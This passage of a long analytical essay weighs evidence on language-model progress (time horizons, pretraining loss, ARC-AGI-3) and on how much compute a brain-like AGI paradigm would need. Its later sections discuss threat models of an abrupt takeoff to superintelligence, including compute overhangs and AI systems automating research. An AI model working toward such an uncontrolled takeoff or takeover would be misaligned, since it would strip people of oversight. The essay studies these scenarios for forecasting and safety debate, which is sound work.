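METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails half of them, and in May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A plateau around that level could therefore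 come from the test rather than the models.

### Pretraining slowed, then sped up

Sutskever's remark was about pretraining alone, and neither Epoch's index nor METR's horizons can test it, because both measure finished models. OpenAI published more direct evidence in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining penalty, which he calls log-perplexity, for the company's models since GPT-3.5, before any later training. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of the training data, and a lower figure means better prediction.

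According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave to the correct next token was 37, 40 and 47 percent respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures. The penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Sutskever was therefore largely right about the years he had in mind, at least at OpenAI. In those years, pretraining improved slowly while Epoch's index climbed faster than before, so the later stages of training probably produced most of the gains. The machine learning researcher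 Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed company.

One company's code is a narrow sample. A model trained on more code in a similar style would score better on it without becoming more capable in general, and companies can't easily compare their figures because they use different training data and split text into tokens differently. The new pace also can't last long. A fall of 0.156 a year from 0.76 would bring the penalty to zero in about five years, and at zero a model would predict every token a programmer wrote with certainty. That is impossible, so the decline has to slow before then, whether or not the models keep becoming more capable.

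### Games without instructions

Chollet's benchmarks test the critics' case more fairly, because he designed them to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the coloured-grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to press controls to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

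ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. People can solve every game. An AI system's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs, so a program that tries everything does badly.

GPT-6 Astra's results vary greatly with the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

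ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8 percent on it, and Astra scored 62.7 percent two months later. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage did the same.

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With its reasoning setting off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best score on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two memory features tripled the company's scores on the games.

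Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It also took notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and which way it faced.

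Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's article before publication, so it is a reasonable guide to his present view. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't consider it AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This assessment is far more favourable than "dead end", though someone who believes in a permanent gap could agree with all of it. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where there is no set goal.

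Newer models have not improved in every respect. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but had become worse in many practical ways. He kept using an older Anthropic model for most of his work.

### The sealed box

The argument for a permanent gap has had to change in response to these results. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He said it had never been the right term, because it suggests that a system stops improving at everything, while chess engines are still getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the human brain in certain respects, however much they improve in others. When pressed, he admitted that the models' current abilities would probably have surprised him.

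Byrnes doubts that language models could build science and an economy from nothing, as people did. He imagines millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He thinks they would fail to keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

His reason is that a model keeps most of its knowledge in its adjustable numbers, which can hold a great deal, and the rest in its context, the text it is currently working with, which can't grow indefinitely. Byrnes grants that a model might come up with an important new concept, such as schemes, which transformed algebraic geometry around 1960. But he doubts that it could then play with the concept for months, derive others from it, and build on those, if all of this had to stay in the context.

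Training on their own work wouldn't by itself help the models in the box. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. If it writes a thousand answers, about 700 will be A, and training on them will leave its probabilities about the same. If it favours its likelier answer when it writes, for example by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, then three rounds of training move A to 0.84, 0.97 and 0.999, and the model becomes almost certain without learning anything. Byrnes expects the models' mistakes to become entrenched in a similar way, making them less intelligent over time.

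To avoid this, something outside the model has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A proof checker can do so in mathematics, and the virtual world could do so for engineering, since a bridge built there either stands or falls. One reply to Byrnes is that models could pass on only finished work, as human generations do with reviewed papers and textbooks. Byrnes accepts that training on such work might help a little. But he points out that human mathematicians built their subject without any proof-checking software, and he expects errors to accumulate anyway.

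The thought experiment also doesn't specify whether the models can change their own weights. If they can't, they resemble a civilisation whose members form no lasting memories, and their failure would show only that continual learning matters, which few people dispute. If they can write and run their own training programs, the question becomes whether language models could invent a better way of learning. The gap might then be real today but temporary, because the models could close it themselves.

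### Evidence for and against a permanent gap

Byrnes also describes a test that, unlike the sealed box, someone could run. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated, unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, an AI coding assistant would be worse at using it than he would. This is the kind of commitment Carlini asked of sceptics in 2025. He wanted them to name in advance a line that language models can't cross, and to change their minds if the models crossed it. He thought models had already partly crossed three of the four candidate lines he listed. He argued that nobody has found a law that limits language models the way physical laws stop a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon.

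ARC-AGI-3 resembles Byrnes's test on a small scale, because Astra had to learn the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra did worse when it had only its own notes, which suggests that memory is already a problem for it, as Byrnes would expect. But OpenAI largely solved the problem with better bookkeeping, without changing the model's weights. The games are short, so it is unclear whether bookkeeping would still be enough after a year of work in which each idea depends on the last.

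Results in research mathematics are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. He attributes language models' success at Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of published problems and the limited stock of techniques needed to solve them. That explanation is weaker for problems no one had solved. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, some set of closed loops covers every link exactly twice. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki also described a model that, after an upgrade, answered one long-standing question after another in a single Slack thread.

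A model could do all this and still fail in the sealed box, because people posed the questions and supplied most of the concepts. A model developing a new theory and then extending it for months would be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI mathematics paper that may contain new theory, but a dispute over which earlier work it should have cited puts its originality in doubt.

Results on messier kinds of research give the critics some support. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results are what one would expect if models improve fastest where a computer can check the answers. But a flat stretch doesn't prove a permanent gap, since OpenAI's pretraining penalty was nearly flat for about three years before it began to fall quickly.

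The evidence therefore counts against most of the specific limits people have proposed. The sealed-box claim has not been refuted, partly because it is so hard to test. It would be more convincing if Byrnes or someone else ran the private programming language experiment and models kept failing as they improved.

### Scaling or new ideas

People who believe in scaling can point out that progress has continued since 2024 as developers spent more, while Sutskever or Chollet can answer that it continued only because researchers found something new. Epoch's comparison can't settle this, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power for each answer. The timing is also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1.

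Epoch estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold each year. If a company also uses four times as much computing power as the year before, its effective computing power grows 24-fold, and better methods account for about 56 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

This calculation assumes that ideas and computing power contribute separately. Suppose that a new training method alone would raise a model's score by 2 points, ten times the computing power alone by 4, and the two together by 20. Fourteen of those points depend on having both, so there is no correct way to divide them. Reasoning models seem to work like this. Pachocki says GPT-4 was the first of OpenAI's models good enough at prediction to make productive use of chains of thought, and this made the later reinforcement learning possible. Once researchers had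 the method, they could turn more computing power into more ability. OpenAI similarly credits the faster pretraining gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a model's ability comes from human text than whether scaling or ideas produced it. Pachocki and Byrnes largely agree on the answer. Pachocki writes that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, which is close to Byrnes's view that language models get their power from imitation. But Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge as prediction improves, including some that OpenAI may not be testing for, while Byrnes expects some abilities will never emerge this way.

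These trends describe only language models, so they can't show whether another method will overtake those models. If a rival method scored 100 on Epoch's index today and gained 60 points a year, it would take about a year and a half to pass a language model that started at 167 and gained 14 points a year.

Today's rivals are still far from that. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that searches for short rules without a neural network, much as Chollet recommends. It solved 13.33 percent of the public test of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the coloured-grid puzzles. The three best entries in the 2025 contest did about as well on a private test, but this program cost only $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won that contest, it reached 31.53 percent, which Case and Danger say is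 better than either could do alone. They see a hybrid as more promising than a return to programs without neural networks.

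## How much computing power a new paradigm would need

The cost of training was one of the main reasons people gave up on the older takeover scenario, and Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will remove this obstacle. He guesses that a brain-like AGI could think at human level and human speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could even train it from scratch on one. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute companies used for language models in 2022, which is about 2×10²² operations if GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ is the reference.

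If he is right, the world has a large compute overhang, meaning it already has far more hardware than a new method would need. Companies have filled data centres with chips for language models, and whoever found the new method could immediately run it on the same chips.

The gaming-card example doesn't quite match the thousandth figure. Byrnes's card, the GeForce RTX 4090, performs about 8.3×10¹³ operations a second and would need more than seven years to perform 2×10²². He expects training on a single card to take "many months", which implies roughly a tenth as many operations. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which would finish 2×10²² operations in a little over three weeks at about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second each.

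His main evidence is the human brain, which proves that some learning method can produce new sciences and companies without a data centre. He infers that the method is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a genome of only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. He adds that no fixed law connects computing power to ability. In a 2020 study, transformers and an older kind of network followed different curves.

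The inference from the genome is the weakest of these. The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, which is enough for a lot of complicated design. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who wrote the long comment on Byrnes's essay, thinks the brain is probably much more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn. A small genome also limits only the length of the instructions, and evolution may have needed an enormous search to find them.

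### Estimates from the brain

Byrnes's hardware figure starts from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does.

The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its signals. Nerve cells send electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 spike a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

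Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature gives off at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform each second.

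Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of human learning, or roughly a billion seconds, adds up to about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on these numbers and that the experts he found probably leaned towards low estimates. His figures also assume the right software, which may be very hard to create, and cover only running a finished system. Training one usually takes far more computing power.

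In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues for the low end. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and allows one operation per spike. He would then divide by perhaps 100, because engineers who understood how the brain learns could program that method directly on a chip without imitating neurons. He considers 10¹⁴ operations per second a very conservative upper limit, and the RTX 4090 almost reaches it.

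Byrnes says he gives no justification for the factor of 100, but he uses video games to illustrate the principle that exact copying takes much more computing power than loose imitation. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Looser imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example supports Byrnes, since exact copying needed a PC more than 100 times as fast as loose imitation did. But even the loose imitations needed a PC eight times as fast as the console, because PCs and consoles work differently, and the difference between graphics cards and brains is much larger.

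One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raised such a difference. The card reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, because it can then reuse each number it loads many times. Spikes are scattered, so a program that followed them would spend most of its time fetching numbers from memory. The card can load about 10¹² bytes a second. If each of 10¹⁴ spikes a second needed its own one-byte load, the card could keep up with only 1 percent of them.

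Byrnes expects memory to be less of a problem because he thinks an adult brain stores very little. He first estimated 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. That is more than the card's own memory can hold, but he also argues that most memories lie dormant at any moment, so the program wouldn't have to read them. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 cards because of memory. That would rule out the gaming PC, but 1,000 cards is still a small cluster by the standards of companies that train language models.

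The amount of computation needed for training is more uncertain. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a year of work takes about 3×10²¹ operations. Training would then take about 6×10²² operations at Byrnes's ratio, but about 10³⁰ at a ratio of 300 million, which is fifty thousand times as many as GPT-4's training took.

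Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to differences between algorithms. Some researchers think the brain could benefit from millions of years of learning, and that people stop after decades only because they die. The brain shows that a learner can manage with a ratio of 20, but the first systems built on a new method may need a much higher one. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in training, while a person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000.

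### The overhang in numbers

Suppose a company can do a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4's. On Byrnes's estimate, the same computing power would be enough to train a brain-like AGI 25,000 times. If the company's cluster performs those operations in 100 days, it does about 6×10¹⁹ a second. It could then run nearly 600,000 copies of the trained system at human speed, if each needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A group that successfully trained one such system could therefore have the equivalent of a very large workforce almost at once.

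Greenblatt expects a much less efficient start. He thinks the first version to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, though it would already surpass people at some tasks. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, training that version would take 10²⁷, or 200 days on the company's cluster. If running it were equally inefficient, at 10¹⁸ operations a second per copy, the cluster could support only about 60 copies.

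| Assumption | Operations for one training | Trainings that 5×10²⁶ operations would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2×10²² | 25,000 |
| 20 years of learning at Byrnes's upper limit for the brain | 6×10²² | about 8,000 |
| 30 years of learning at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ a second | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| Greenblatt: 1,000 times that lifetime | 10²⁷ | half of one |

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Byrnes's 2023 estimate applied to a mature method, three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Greenblatt can accept that such a method might eventually run on a gaming card, but he expects that more than a year earlier, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

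Byrnes has since argued that the efficient version will come almost immediately. He thinks researchers will speed up the method while it still looks irrelevant, because nobody would wait through a year-long training run when a few months of work could shorten it. This is plausible for a small group with little money. But if an early, wasteful version could already do something valuable, an investor might buy more chips rather than wait for better code. Byrnes doesn't expect the method to become valuable before it becomes efficient, because he thinks language models will already do most of what a weak version could offer.

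### How quickly language models became cheaper to train

If the first version needs 1,000 times too much computing power, the length of the delay depends on how fast researchers can improve it. Such improvement has been studied most in language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attributed only a 7.2-fold gain (range 3.3 to 45.7) to the transformer, so most of the progress seemed to come from many other inventions.

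Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those inventions. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power each model then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. The improvements overlapped, so one set that would have cut computing power 21.7-fold if the separate savings had multiplied cut it only 7.9-fold. Even after adding estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

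They found most of the missing gain when they trained larger models. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77.

The factor grows because the transformer's errors shrink faster as computing power increases. As an illustration with invented exponents, suppose the reducible part of the error falls as C^(−0.10) for the LSTM and C^(−0.16) for the transformer, where C is the number of operations. The transformer's advantage then grows as C^(1 − 0.10/0.16), or C^0.375, so every tenfold increase in the budget multiplies it by about 2.4. If a company used the same transformer every year and only increased its budget, its algorithms would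 seem to keep improving when compared with an LSTM.

The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. Until 2022, many developers followed advice from 2020 to enlarge the network faster than the training data as budgets grew. Work on the Chinchilla model then showed that they should enlarge both in equal proportion. The correction hardly matters for small models but matters a good deal for large ones.

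Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM for 2023 budgets. The move to early transformers accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold. These multiply to about 1,300-fold, so everything else they counted contributes only a factor of 2.6.

Ho objected in Epoch AI's newsletter that this result depends on a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. He still accepts the main point, and has criticised the assumption in his own earlier paper that every company's methods were equally good at any given date. Another researcher calculated that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

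A smaller study, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), found a similar pattern. Three improvements that help at any scale together cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of only 3.5. Josephson estimates from other studies that the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. He ran tests at only one model size, so he relied on the literature to decide which improvements need scale.

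*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a figure of 21,400-fold for the gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025, which implies a doubling about every seven months. It calculates that if every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from a single change, the switch to transformers.

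### The tenfold estimate

Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised computing efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks they left out.

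He thinks most other progress came from better data, methods that let models handle longer texts, and fitting programs to particular chips. The last is limited because a chip can't be in use more than 100 percent of the time.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods were improving efficiency about fourfold each year. Over seven years this would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes does not find credible. He suspects Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. But he admits he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows as much about it as almost anyone. Some of his readers replied that Amodei meant the current rate and that progress had been slower before.

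Other readers thought Byrnes's figure was too low. One listed many recent inventions that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a way of adjusting the network's numbers that he thought saved a factor of 2 by itself. Byrnes had first estimated a total of 3 to 5 and raised it to 10 after such comments. One of the paper's authors pointed out that the study covered only the years up to mid-2023, so its results can't show that later progress was small.

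As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the program to the chips, and 8 to better training text.

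He chose the four factors so that they multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible. The account is still a useful example of how much the rate of improvement depends on what one counts. The cost halved about every nine months over the seven years. Without cheaper hardware, it would have halved about every 13 months, and without cheaper hardware or better text, only about every 23 months.

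Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for all software progress. Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. Unlike the studies of pretraining, his estimate includes better data and the later stages of training. He says the number is rough and could easily change.

### Applying the record to a new method

If a new method started out needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, it would close that gap in three years if efficiency rose tenfold a year, Ho's estimate. Closing it would take about seven years if the computation needed halved every eight months, eleven if it halved every 13 months, and 26 if efficiency rose 30 percent a year. A new method probably couldn't use every source of progress included in the fastest estimate. For example, a system that learns from its own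 experience would gain little from better human text, and Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress in language models.

Byrnes argues that researchers quickly bring a method close to the best efficiency it allows, and he cites the slow gains since the transformer as evidence. On this view, a new method would get close to its best efficiency soon after it first worked.

But a method that improves little after its first version may still need a lot of computing power. Suppose Greenblatt is right that the first version needs 10²⁷ operations, and Byrnes is right that core improvements would cut that only by a factor of 10. The mature method would still need 10²⁶, five times as many as GPT-4. A small gain after the first version therefore supports Byrnes's argument only if the method is already about as efficient as the brain when it first works. The history of language models can't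 show whether a new method would be, because it includes no method as efficient as the brain.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a closer comparison, since it replaced one learning system with another. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 to 29 times less computing power, and estimates for larger budgets put the saving in the hundreds or more. Byrnes expects a system trained with 2×10²² operations to do things that language models can't do after 5×10²⁶, a difference of at least 25,000-fold. He can reply that LSTMs and transformers both learn by predicting text, so they are too similar to set a limit on what a very different method could do. That is reasonable, but it leaves his estimate dependent almost entirely on evidence from the brain.

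The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. If a new method behaved the same way, it might look only slightly better in small experiments and show its full strength on a large cluster, which would put a small team at a disadvantage. The discovery could still cause a sudden jump, but it would happen inside a company that already had the hardware. Forethought points out that such a method becomes more valuable the later someone finds it. An invention that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 3 at today's scale might cut it by a factor of 100 at future scales. So a long wait for the next paradigm could make its arrival more abrupt, even if the method always needed a lot of computing power.

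Forethought also warns against applying past rates to larger budgets. If each level of computing power makes different inventions useful, future inventions might be more or less powerful than past ones. The evidence could therefore raise or lower estimates of how fast algorithms would improve if computing power stopped growing.

The size of the first training run matters for regulation. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research into better algorithms. The limit would stop Greenblatt's first version, which would use 1,000 times that many operations. Byrnes's would use only a fiftieth of the limit, so regulators would have to find it another way.

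## How long the step from first results to superintelligence would take

A method that needs little computing power could still take decades to perfect. Whether it would catch the world by surprise depends on how much research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit in calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run could take a system from irrelevance to superintelligence, perhaps within one week.

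He starts counting when many people believe the method will soon lead to AGI, or when it does intellectual work that language models can't do. Before that, he expects the method's status to resemble that of probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. That field has enthusiasts, a few good benchmark results and some niche customers, but most AI researchers ignore it. Earlier work on the method doesn't count towards the 30.

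### Byrnes's argument

The estimate rests on three premises:

1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack.
2. A system that doesn't imitate people has to do most of the work of becoming superintelligent before it is useful at all.
3. Once the system is useful, no remaining obstacle would take researchers long to remove.

If all three are true, researchers who get such a system to do anything impressive have almost built superintelligence, and they don't need the system to improve itself to finish.

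Byrnes expects the finished system to have gaps in its knowledge but to fill them quickly. He compares it to a million fast-thinking copies of von Neumann who may never have heard of cryptocurrency. If someone asked them about it, they would spend a day reading and experimenting, which would feel like months or years to them, and would then understand it better than any human expert.

Training could slow the process even if little research remained, since a person takes about twenty years to grow up. Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, because computers can run faster than brains and learn from many experiences in parallel. He assumes a speedup of at least 100 times, which would cut twenty years to about ten weeks or less. Two weeks would require a speedup of about 500 times. Even at ten weeks per run, researchers could complete ten runs in a row in two years.

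Developers could also choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would require one group to be far ahead, keep its methods secret, and use its lead for testing. He expects that to add months at most.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Other people expect a fast takeoff for a different reason, and Bostrom's formula makes the difference clear:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

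Optimisation power is Bostrom's term for the effort that goes into improving a system. The system can improve quickly because that effort is very large or because improvements are easy to make.

By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027* assumes that the gap between first results and superintelligence takes millions of person-years to cross. To cross a gap of one million person-years in a year, a company would need the equivalent of a million researchers, which it could only get from AI systems. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that a company whose AI systems had just taken over all its research could run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which would match a million researchers. If the gap is only 30 person-years, as Byrnes thinks, 30 people could cross it in a year.

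Progress through AI researchers speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose software efficiency S grows as E^r, where E is total research effort so far, and AI systems do the research, so E grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long, and progress slows.

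Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and a probability of about 60 percent that progress would keep accelerating at first. My simple equation leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow them down.

Byrnes's route doesn't depend on r. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put great weight on AI systems becoming good at AI research. Byrnes thinks a system that could do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, so the critical step would be over and self-improvement would only shorten the last stretch. The two routes could also combine. If an AI workforce equal to a million researchers already existed when Byrnes's method appeared, it would do 30 person-years of work in about sixteen minutes, and progress would then be limited by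 the length of a training run.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Byrnes's main evidence for a simple core is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning method. People use the cortex to see, speak and plan. The same brain design also produced farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

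Byrnes draws a more radical conclusion from this than most people who expect AGI. He thinks neither engineers nor AI systems will need to adapt AI to each new job, such as controlling a robot. An economist might say that engineers have to do this, and someone who expects language models to reach AGI might say that AI systems will. A person at the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, and Byrnes expects one AGI design to learn any job in the same way.

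Greenblatt sees little difference between the last two views. He cares how quickly and cheaply a system becomes able to do a job, whether it learns the job directly or designs a training programme for itself and then goes through it.

He also doubts that a simple core means development would be quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet the field took many years to develop such models. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that the brain might depend on something like twenty separate inventions, each hard to find. Researchers might have an early AGI after finding a few of them and still need years to find the rest. In the meantime, their AGI might be extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker.

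Evolution gives this objection some support, because it works by small steps and keeps a change only if it helps the animal. Each part of the brain's method must therefore have been useful before the later parts existed, so a partial copy should also be useful. The commenter admits that one step could still have provided most of the benefit.

One reply is that engineers don't have to copy the brain's parts in the order evolution added them. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. Another part of the reply is that rat brains may already contain all the basic ideas, so a researcher who understood them could get to human level by changing one number and buying more chips.

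Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the bad versions won't be impressive enough for him to start counting. This is a good answer to the argument from evolution, because a rat's brain is very useful to the rat, but nobody would pay for an artificial one to do office work while language models are available. However, it also means his estimate depends partly on how he defines the starting point. As language models improve, the new method has to do more before anyone counts it as impressive, so less work remains between that point and superintelligence, even if the total stays the same.

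Other readers question whether the core is missing at all. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The reader adds that several newer network designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader, who has modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions), suspects in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that language models mainly lack an equivalent of these deeper regions, so AGI might be a language model with extra parts attached. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know about the useful functions of those regions, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help.

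### Apes and people

An older argument for a sudden jump compares humans with chimpanzees. Little evolution separates the two, yet only humans have built cities and power stations. If AI developed in the same way, a system slightly below human level might be about as useful as a chimpanzee, and a small improvement might then enable it to run a company.

Christiano has described the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans as the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he finds it weak. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and keeps only the changes that help in the current environment. Chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution did not select them for it. AI developers do select for useful work, so by this reasoning they should get a fair amount of it from systems well below human level.

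*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this reply "changing selection pressures" and finds it less certain than its influence suggests. One reason is that AI developers might also overlook a simple change for a long time, as evolution apparently did. Developers search for improvements deliberately, but they search hardest where they expect to earn money soon, and Byrnes's method would not earn any until late in its development.

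### How much of the work comes before the system is useful

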